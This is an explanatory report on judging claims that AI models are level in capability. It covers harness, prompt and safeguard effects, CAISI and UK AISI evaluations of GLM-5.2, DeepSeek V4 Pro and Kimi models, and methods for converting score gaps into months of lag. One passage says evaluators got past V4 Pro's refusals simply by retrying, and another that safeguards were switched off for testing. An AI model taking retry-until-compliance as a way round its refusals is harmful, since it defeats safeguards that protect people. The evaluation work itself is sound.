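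Researchers disagree about whether the choice of harness matters less as models improve. Epoch AI reports that harnesses matter most for weaker models. Starace (2026) predicted the same in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before running a controlled test, but his results contradicted the prediction. He tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and reading files. On the harder questions, the harness changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, by 14 points, or by 28 when he excluded runs affected by a software fault. GPT-5.5's score changed by only six points. Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode, and one harness had different tools, so these numbers may not apply to launch scores, for which developers usually turn reasoning up.

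Government evaluations have the same problem. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), harness and token budget. This would not affect the comparison if every score fell equally, but DeepSeek reported a near tie, with 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured a five-point gap, with 74% and 79%. Chance could explain much of that difference, because CAISI's scores have standard errors of two to three points, but CAISI's setup may also have suited Opus better.

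A useful footnote names the harness for each model and the source of each score, and Moonshot's footnotes do this well. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, and reported the best score it could find for each rival in any harness. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in the harness that the official leaderboard uses. On Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, K3 did slightly better in Claude Code than in Kimi Code. Moonshot's choice of harness therefore did little to raise K3's scores on those last two benchmarks.

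### Prompt

The wording of a prompt can matter even when the model only has to answer a question. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence score. A drop of that size would have put GLM-5.2 clearly last on the 30-problem competition where five models scored between 97% and 100%. Readers might then have mistaken the effect of the prompt for weaker mathematical ability.

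CAISI probably didn't use that prompt for every model, because the mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in its GLM-5.2 report match those it had published in May, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Leaving the prompt out for other models is reasonable if they were already scoring as well as they could without special instructions, but a different prompt might have raised their scores too.

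*There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested how far such choices can change a ranking. It ran 12 open models on 3,679 questions with 26 combinations of prompt format and scoring method. Google's Gemma 4 31B came first in 16 combinations, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B in eight, and two other models in one each. These models are much weaker than the ones in most parity claims, and Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA-Diamond scores suggests that the best models' scores vary less on simple questions. Still, an evaluator could have named a different winner by choosing any of several other ordinary formats.

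Readers can check the comparison's footnote for the exact prompt or a link to it, any instructions that only one model received, and the temperature setting. The Decoder reports that common testing programs set temperature to 0.0, 0.5 or 1.0 by default, so even evaluators who keep the defaults may be running different tests.

### Refusals and fallback models

A safety filter can lower a model's score on tasks the model could have done. Some services refuse the filtered request, while others send it to a different, usually weaker model, called a fallback. Either response can make an unrestricted rival look closer in ability than it is.

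For some of its tests, Moonshot disclosed how often Claude Fable 5 switched to a fallback. On SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long software projects, this happened on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot acknowledged that the switching might have lowered Fable 5's score. K3's lead of 42 to 35 is therefore weak evidence that it was the more capable model. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, K3 led Fable 5 by 28.3 to 25.7, and the leaderboard marked 40% of Fable 5's tasks as downgraded.

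Refusals could also have decided the order on Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, which has 80 tasks, some of them related to cybersecurity. K3 scored 72.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8, with ten refusals. If those ten tasks counted as zero, Sol's average on the other 70 was:

64.8 × 80 / 70 = 74.1

If Sol had done as well on the tasks it refused as on those it attempted, it would have finished about a point ahead of K3 instead of eight behind. The refused tasks may have been harder, in which case Sol would have gained less. The published score is still the better guide for customers.

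CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 report, as it did for Kimi K3. These safeguards are filters that run alongside the public versions and block dangerous requests. CAISI left the models' trained tendency to refuse in place. GLM-5.2 had no system-level safeguards to remove, because someone who downloads a model doesn't have to run any.

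DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, mostly ones that involved working out how a program functions from its compiled code. UK AISI got past these refusals by trying again a few times. An evaluator that counted each refusal as a failure would have reported a lower score for V4 Pro.

Readers can check footnotes for the phrases "with fallback", "safeguards disabled" and "refusals". The most useful footnotes also include how many tasks were affected and whether the evaluator scored them as zero, left them out or retried them. Without that information, a tie in cybersecurity or biology is especially hard to interpret.

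### Running an open-weight model

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has to make choices that its developer normally makes, such as how precisely to store the parameters. Storing each parameter in eight bits instead of 16 makes a model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. CAISI used the eight-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. Moonshot trained K3 to work at even lower precision, so running it that way does not put it at a disadvantage.

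Hosting companies make these choices too, and customers may not know about them. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes Artificial Analysis's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's scores on AIME 2025 differed surprisingly between hosts, even at the same reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis averaged 32 runs for each host, so variation between runs is an unlikely explanation.

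CAISI checks its setup by first trying to match a score that the developer has published. For GLM-5.2, it did this on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics competition, AIME 2026. The check would reveal a badly damaged model, but both tests consist of separate questions, so it might miss faults that affect only long tasks. For example, Moonshot's instructions for K3 require the user's software to send back the model's earlier reasoning at every step. Test software that dropped this reasoning could lower K3's score on a long programming task without affecting its score on GPQA-Diamond.

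Readers should check the footnotes of an outside test for the company that hosted the model, the numerical precision it ran at, and a statement that the evaluator matched one of the developer's own scores, ideally on a long task. If an early outside test finds an open model far behind and its footnotes give none of this, it is worth waiting for a second test before concluding that the developer exaggerated.

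### Two fair rules

An evaluator can reasonably test every model under identical conditions or test each under the best conditions it can find for that model, but the two approaches measure different things.

Testing models under identical conditions shows which does better in one particular setup, which is what a company needs to know if it already has a harness and wants to replace the model inside it. The results are also easier to check, because there is only one setup to reproduce. But no setup is neutral. PI and OpenHands each treated Claude and GPT identically but reached opposite conclusions about which was better.

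Testing each model under its best conditions shows how much it can do when someone makes a serious effort to get good results. This suits a customer who can choose the harness as well as the model, and a government worried about misuse, since attackers can adapt their tools to the model they have. UK AISI acknowledges that its scores for open-weight models are probably a little too low by this standard, but it hasn't published a measurement of the difference.

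Making an equal effort for every model is difficult because developers know their own models best. Even a developer's own harness may not be the right choice for its model. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT never got its highest score with Codex. Evaluators who try many setups and keep the best result will also pick up some lucky scores, so they should try about the same number of setups for each model.

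Many evaluations combine the two rules. CAISI gives every model the same harness and token budgets, but it follows each open-weight developer's advice on settings such as temperature, and it used Z.ai's prompt for mathematics. This is a sensible compromise, although CAISI's agentic results could be too low for a model that needs a different harness.

Google's MMLU chart and xAI's AIME chart followed neither rule, because each gave the company's own model better conditions than its rival. xAI's comparisons had improved by August 2026. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* describes the launch table for Grok 4.6, in which xAI used the best score it could find for each rival, regardless of who had published it. A competitor had the top score on seven of the table's ten benchmarks.

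Parity claims are strongest when they hold both in each company's preferred setup and in a standard one. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors test each new model both ways and publish both scores at launch. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing models in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change. Until that is common, readers can make a rough comparison by looking up the rival's best published score on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. For Grok 3, that would have meant comparing its 77.3% with the rival's 86.6%.

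## Comparing the claim with later independent evaluations

Readers can make all of these checks from the release material and the first rankings. Days or weeks later, an outside evaluator may provide a harder test by running the model on tasks the developer didn't choose. GLM-5.2 is the best example because Z.ai named the rivals it claimed to match, and CAISI then tested GLM-5.2 alongside one of them.

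### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, calling it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. It also placed the model's capability "between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models used similar numbers of tokens. Z.ai was therefore claiming a lag of between about three weeks, the age of Opus 4.8 at the time, and about two months, the age of Opus 4.7.

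Z.ai had some evidence for this. According to The Decoder, the company's launch chart covered three benchmarks of long coding projects, and GLM-5.2 usually came just behind Opus 4.8. On PostTrainBench, in which a model has to improve smaller AI models by training them further, GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Others soon made broader claims. The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quoted David Sacks saying GLM-5.2 was "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". He put it just below Opus 4.8 and level with GPT-5.5. The word "available" matters because the US government had just forced Anthropic to suspend its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign users. Only weeks earlier, Sacks had estimated America's lead at six to nine months.

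The claims about cybersecurity grew in a similar way. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that the model was competitive on specific tasks, such as detecting vulnerabilities, in tests by two software companies, Semgrep and Graphistry. Two days later, Sivesind (2026) covered the Semgrep results in *Alert* under a headline stating that GLM-5.2 had "Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding".

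CAISI completed its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. The table shows its results on six of nine benchmarks. The other three are mathematics competitions on which every model scored at least 95%. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model from April 2026.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
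| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 on all nine benchmarks, so Sacks's comparison did not hold up. Z.ai's own claim was about coding, where GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench, about three standard errors, and by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public and partly contaminated. Both gaps are about 0.8 in log-odds, so GLM-5.2 was clearly behind Opus 4.8 by a similar margin on two very different software tests.

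CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both of the models Z.ai had named. Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May, almost the same as Opus 4.8 in July, so PortBench doesn't detect whatever Anthropic improved between the two versions. The benchmark therefore can't place a model between them, but GLM-5.2 scored well below both.

But some evidence supports Z.ai's claim. In July, Moonshot AI, a competitor with no reason to favor Z.ai, published recomputed FrontierSWE scores showing GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.8. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 also placed second in Arena's front-end coding ranking, ahead of Anthropic's Opus models. Z.ai's claim seems to have been accurate for some long projects and for web pages, but wrong for rewriting programs and repairing well-known software, so it was too broad.

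CAISI's token limit might explain part of the PortBench gap. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 writes noticeably more per task than other open-weight models, and the limit counts every output token in full. If GLM-5.2 often ran out of tokens, its score understates what it could do with a higher limit. CAISI did not report how often it ran out.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out. The difference between Z.ai's two months and CAISI's six doesn't mean Z.ai exaggerated, because Z.ai was describing coding and CAISI was averaging over several domains. Sacks's comparison was general, though, and his earlier estimate of six to nine months was closer to CAISI's result than his later one.

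In cybersecurity, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview. That result rules out a general claim that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at hacking, but it does not settle the claim about finding bugs, because ExploitBench tests whether a model can build an attack from a known flaw, whereas Semgrep tested whether models could find flaws.

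CAISI also ranked GLM-5.2 higher among open models than Z.ai had. Z.ai had claimed to lead open models only in coding and had published no cybersecurity scores. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model overall at its release, and probably the best at cybersecurity. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai published vulnerability-detection scores for its next model, GLM-5.3, and called them competitive with leading American systems.

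### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier open-weight model, on November 6, 2025. CAISI's evaluation, published 36 days later, found that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. K2 Thinking was still behind two older models, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on agentic cybersecurity and software tasks.

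| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 73.5% |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 50.5% | 36.7% | 65.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 83.8% | 79.3% | 86.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.3% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1% | 86.2% | 91.8% |

The verdict on parity depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. K2 Thinking appeared to have caught up with GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro and SMT 2025, but GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many tasks on Cybench.

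"Modest" is also CAISI's judgment, and its own numbers could support a different one. K2 Thinking's gain over DeepSeek V3.1 ranged from zero on Cybench to 14 points on CVE-Bench. The seven-point gap with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence too, because Epoch AI found that changing the harness could move K2 Thinking's score on that benchmark by up to 15%. A different harness is much less likely to explain the 33-point gap on Cybench.

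### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Claims about American rivals get less of this scrutiny, but the two government institutes have published enough to compare one close pair, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both from April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of hacking tasks sorted by how long a human expert would need. On the six longest, which would take an expert at least eight hours, Mythos Preview succeeded every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once testers removed the 2.5-million-token limit.

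The two models tied at the ceiling of the test. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so UK AISI could not tell how either model would do on longer tasks.

Its simulated network attacks are harder. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Together, these results favor Mythos Preview, but not conclusively.

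In CAISI's July results, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by five points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, only slightly more than one standard error. But Mythos Preview led by 16.5 points on ExploitBench, more than ten standard errors. The two models were therefore about equal at solving hacking challenges, while Mythos Preview was much better at turning a known flaw into a working attack.

PortBench, whose tasks are private, provides the best evidence of a real tie between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. One scored 78.0% and the other 80.1%, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 3.6 points. The test can separate strong models, since both scores are well below the maximum and Opus 4.8 scored more than 17 points lower. A claim that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview at rewriting programs would therefore have held up. The same claim about repairing software would be doubtful, because Mythos Preview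 led by nearly nine points on SWE-bench Verified.

A tie can also end without either company announcing a new model. AISI ran these tests on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in training) than the one it first evaluated. The newer checkpoint did better, though both were called Mythos Preview.

### Ten claims and their outcomes

The table lists these claims with others from 2025 and 2026. "Days" is the number of days from the model's release to the independent result, and some entries are approximate.

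| Claim, and who made it | Implied lag | Independent result | Days | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier slightly (DeepSeek) | 3–6 months | About 8 months overall (CAISI) | 30 or fewer | Down |
| GLM-5.2 codes at a level between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 (Z.ai) | 3 weeks to 2 months | Below Opus 4.6 on PortBench (CAISI) | 31 | Down, in part |
| GLM-5.2 is the best open model for coding (Z.ai) | None | Probably the best open model overall (CAISI) | 31 | Upheld, too modest |
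| GLM-5.2 is level with GPT-5.5 (Sacks) | About 2 months | About 6 months overall (CAISI) | 31 | Down |
| Kimi K3 beats Opus 4.8 but trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Moonshot) | Not stated | Third, comparable to Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis) | 1 | Mostly upheld |
| Kimi K3 trails GPT-5.6 Sol (Moonshot) | Not stated | Ahead of Sol on office projects (Artificial Analysis) | 5 | Up, in one domain |
| America's lead is gone after Kimi K3 (Axios) | None | Far behind in cybersecurity (UK AISI and CAISI) | 7 | Down, in one domain |
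| Llama 4 Maverick is second on Arena (Meta) | None | Released version ranked 32nd (Arena) | Under 30 | Down |
| GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on long hacking tasks (UK AISI) | None | Equal on hacking challenges, behind on exploits (CAISI) | About 90 | Mixed |
| Fable 5.2 equals GPT-6.2 Astra overall (Epoch AI's index) | None | Ahead on Epoch AI's work tasks, slightly behind on GDPx | Under 30 | Mixed |

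Sacks and Axios made the two broadest claims without having built or tested the models, and later testing contradicted both claims. The developers of the three Chinese models made more accurate claims. Moonshot's ranking mostly held up, and DeepSeek's estimate was wrong by two to five months if CAISI's method is sound. Meta's claim was the least accurate, because it advertised the rating of a version that nobody could download.

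None of the claims about overall ability turned out to be too modest. The two claims that were revised upward were narrower, one about coding among open models and the other about a comparison with a single rival. This suggests discounting a claim of overall parity until independent results arrive, though ten claims about a few models are too few to estimate by how much.

The quickest independent evaluations were also the narrowest. Within a week of launch, outsiders could offer a composite index, an office-work test or an assessment of one domain. CAISI's broader comparisons took up to a month for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and by then fewer people were paying attention. One day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, CAISI published its finding that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

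### How rarely anyone checks

Most claims never get an independent result on the same benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairings had results from only one party. That party is often an outside leaderboard, and most of these results are not unchecked claims by developers. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

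Agentic benchmarks are also the ones developers now rely on most to show that a model can do real work. Reuel and colleagues found that the records for every agentic result in the collection included neither a description of how the model was supposed to carry out the evaluation nor the limits it worked under.

The study also shows that scores often differ when several organizations report the same measure, but its headline figures don't show whether developers' scores tend to be higher. It uses the same 5% threshold for disagreement on every benchmark and doesn't account for chance. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, a difference of two correct answers is enough to exceed that threshold. So the finding that about half of these comparisons disagree is a reason to doubt small gaps, but it isn't evidence that developers inflate their scores.

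There is little evidence on the direction of the differences. Epoch AI's check of GPQA-Diamond scores found no significant inflation. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 were lower than DeepSeek's, and the gap was larger for V4 Pro. That larger gap could just as easily reflect CAISI's harness as flattering figures from DeepSeek.

### Is CAISI a fair judge?

Several of the downward revisions in the table rest on CAISI's tests, so it matters whether CAISI can be trusted to judge Chinese models. Hartford, who makes uncensored open models, makes the harshest case against trusting it in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He calls CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek "a political hit piece disguised as science". He argues that the US government wanted to protect American companies from a free competitor and relied on secret benchmarks nobody else could run.

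The political interest is openly stated. NIST says that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and calls the center key to its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI's supporters value it partly for this. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd (2026) praised its leading role in publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones.

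But most of Hartford's essay is about security and censorship rather than ability. Hartford concedes that DeepSeek's models do slightly worse on certain benchmarks, but CAISI found a larger gap. According to NIST, the best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Hartford also complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but the evaluation included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

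CAISI has since published several findings that an agency interested only in promoting American products would have left out. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on most benchmarks. When it tested whether hidden instructions could hijack GLM-5.2, none of the publicly available attacks it tried worked. Its 2026 reports are also more careful in tone than the 2025 announcement, with words like "probably" and error bars on the main comparisons.

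A more serious worry is that officials could influence which results the public sees. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. In a letter, Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared three weeks later.

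CAISI's leadership was also unstable. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), leaving NIST's director in charge. NIST's website now lists the center under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

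None of this shows that anyone changed a score. But readers would have no way to know if officials held back an embarrassing evaluation of an American model. Readers can reasonably trust each of CAISI's published comparisons more than any impression of American superiority they get from the whole list.

#### Private tests

Hartford is right that outsiders can't reproduce a private benchmark. They can't check PortBench for faulty tasks or see whether it happens to reward skills that one company trains for. In May, CAISI said it planned to publish an in-depth description, which would help a little. But the secrecy also guards against contamination.

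One way to judge the objection is to exclude PortBench. GLM-5.2 still trails Opus 4.8 on three public benchmarks, by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, 17 on ExploitBench and nine on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The finding that it was weaker at coding than Opus 4.6 is less secure, because it depends almost entirely on PortBench. Opus 4.6 led by only about four points on SWE-bench Verified, which could easily be chance.

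There is no sign that CAISI built PortBench to favor American models as a group. In the July results, Opus 4.8 scored 17 points below GPT-5.5 on PortBench, even though Opus did better on SWE-bench Verified.

CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before testing V4 Pro, which answers the charge that it picked tests that made the model look bad. It makes no such statement in the GLM-5.2 report, where the results no longer include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and now include ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.2 did badly. The first change probably helped GLM-5.2 and the second hurt it, so together they don't suggest bias. CAISI could remove doubt about how it chooses benchmarks by publishing the list before each evaluation.

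CAISI reproduced developers' own scores, which makes a serious setup error unlikely, but it did so only on short questions, and the largest gaps appeared on long agentic tasks. Scores on those tasks can differ between CAISI's own publications. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint assessment with UK AISI six days later. This difference is small compared with Opus 4.8's 17-point lead, but it would matter if two models' scores were close.

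#### The cost comparison

The objection to CAISI's cost comparisons is stronger. In 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but it based this on a single American model, which was 35% cheaper on average across 13 benchmarks. The claim was about the cost of performing at a similar level on those benchmarks. Hartford treats it as a claim about the price per token and complains that CAISI gave no method for it.

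To choose an American model to compare with V4 Pro, CAISI said it excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. This is a sensible way to find the closest American competitor, but the price rule excludes the expensive models that a customer might be thinking of replacing.

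UK AISI compared different models and got very different results. On cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A price cut may explain part of the difference between the two institutes' results for V4 Pro, since CAISI used a price of $3.48 per million output tokens and Fortune later reported $0.87. But most of the difference probably arises because UK AISI compared V4 Pro with an expensive model and CAISI compared it with a cheap one.

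CAISI's comparison therefore covers only V4 Pro and its nearest American competitor on price, so it can't show whether American or Chinese models are cheaper in general. This weakness doesn't affect CAISI's findings about ability.

### What UK AISI found separately

UK AISI has found a similar result to CAISI's for cybersecurity, which is the best reply to doubts about CAISI. It tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. A technically trained non-expert could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

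Both models did worse on the simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at cybersecurity even when it was released. UK AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore slightly understates how far behind V4 Pro was. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

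CAISI and UK AISI both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity, using mostly different tasks. The institutes are not fully independent, since they work together and CAISI runs its agentic tests in Inspect, an evaluation program that UK AISI publishes. If Inspect's simple harness put GLM-5.2 at a disadvantage, both could have underrated it. Still, UK AISI has a reason not to underrate open models, so its agreement makes deliberate bias in CAISI's cybersecurity result unlikely.

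UK AISI's study tested only cybersecurity, so it doesn't confirm CAISI's overall estimates that GLM-5.2 lags by six months and V4 Pro by eight. It does suggest that open models are catching up in cybersecurity, where AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. But GLM-5.2 only matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict whether later open models will match those jumps.

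### A small and selective sample

Every case in the table where an evaluator estimated a longer lag than the number of months claimed involves one of only two models, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. If evaluators were equally likely to revise a lag up or down, they would revise it up for both models one time in four. The evidence that developers and commentators understate lags is therefore suggestive at best.

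The choice of models also skews the sample. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai since September 2025, but none devoted to an American model, and American models appear in these reports only for comparison. The reports don't show that American companies' parity claims are more reliable than Chinese ones, because CAISI hasn't published a test of the American claims.

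Evaluators also tend to pick models that already look impressive. UK AISI says it chose GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because each was a candidate to be the best open model at cybersecurity when it came out. Some models look impressive at launch partly because of lucky scores or favorably chosen benchmarks, and these usually look worse when retested. A developer that makes a modest claim attracts less attention, so evaluators are less likely to discover that the claim was too modest. Both effects make downward revisions more common in the published record than they would be if evaluators picked new models at random.

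## Converting a score gap into a lead in months

Benchmarks produce scores, but people usually argue about a lead in months. Axios reported that before Kimi K3 came out, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. To make such an estimate, an analyst has to put many test results on one scale and then find when the leader was at the follower's level. The choices made at each step can change the answer a great deal. For K3, one analyst got figures ranging from 1.2 to 11 months.

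### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

"Six months behind" can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. Analysts can measure the backward-looking lag from existing scores, but the forward-looking lag is a forecast, and scaling01 notes that it depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up AI research.

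The two lags are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace, but they differ once the leader speeds up. Suppose two labs each gain one point a month, and the follower is six points behind. Both lags are six months. Then the leader starts gaining two points a month. Three months later it is nine points ahead, and the follower, still gaining one point a month, needs nine months to reach the leader's present level. But the follower is now at the level the leader had six months ago, so the backward-looking lag is still six months. It won't start to grow for another three months, when the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up.

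A government that wants to know how long an advantage will last needs the forward-looking lag. Most published estimates are backward-looking, so they can miss a recent jump by the leader.

### How CAISI puts models on one scale

CAISI's formula, in which the chance of success is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty, is a simple version of item response theory (IRT), a method that psychologists developed for exams. For model i with ability θᵢ and task j with difficulty δⱼ, it is:

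P(success) = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the observed successes and failures. A model that solves tasks most others fail therefore gets a high ability estimate. For its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

It then converts the abilities to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so the 460-point gap between them converts as follows:

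odds ratio = 10^(460 / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are therefore about 14 times as high as V4 Pro's. This doesn't mean it is 14 times as likely to succeed. The Decoder described 400 points as a tenfold jump in probability, which is impossible on any task that the weaker model solves more than 10% of the time. The gain in probability depends on how hard the task is:

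| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Each score has a 95% interval of ±28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap between the scores has an interval of about ±40 points, so the odds ratio could be from 11 to 18.

That interval doesn't cover the choice of tests. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. It tested V4 Pro on only one abstract reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, so that benchmark probably counted as much as both software benchmarks together. V4 Pro's score on it was also among its worst relative to GPT-5.5. Another evaluator could reasonably have given ARC-AGI-2 less weight and found a smaller gap.

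Points on this scale also don't convert into months at a fixed rate. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months before GPT-5.5, so American models took about that long to gain the 460 points. But Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 261 points higher 11 weeks later. At that pace, the 460-point gap would equal a lag of four and a half months.

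### How the Epoch Capabilities Index differs

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from each benchmark's average score instead of from individual tasks. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, predict model m's score on benchmark b as:

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability a model needs to score 50%. The extra term, α, is the slope. A benchmark has a steep slope if its tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can solve most of the others. It has a shallow slope if the tasks range from easy to very hard.

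The same difference in capability produces a larger score gap on a benchmark with a steeper slope. Suppose one model scores 50% on each of two benchmarks, and a rival is half a unit more capable. The rival should score σ(2), or 88%, on a benchmark with a slope of 4, and σ(0.5), or 62%, on one with a slope of 1, so its lead would be 38 points on the first and 12 points on the second.

This approach lets Epoch AI compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap. In the paper, the researchers fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and dropped any model with results on three or fewer. But some of the scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. CAISI's data are cleaner because it used the same harness and token budgets for every model, though ECI covers many more models.

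Both methods assume that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't really true. Claude models did better than ECI predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A lag estimated from overall capability can therefore be wrong for any particular kind of work.

### Three ways to read off the months

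Once the models are on one scale, an analyst has to find the date when the leader was at the follower's level. This can be hard because labs release models every few weeks or months, and the follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models.

The simplest method is to find the older rival model with the closest score and use its age as the lag. A model that scores slightly higher than the follower understates the lag, and one that scores slightly lower overstates it, so a careful analyst reports both figures. Interpolating between the two models gives a single number, but it assumes that the leader improved steadily between the two releases.

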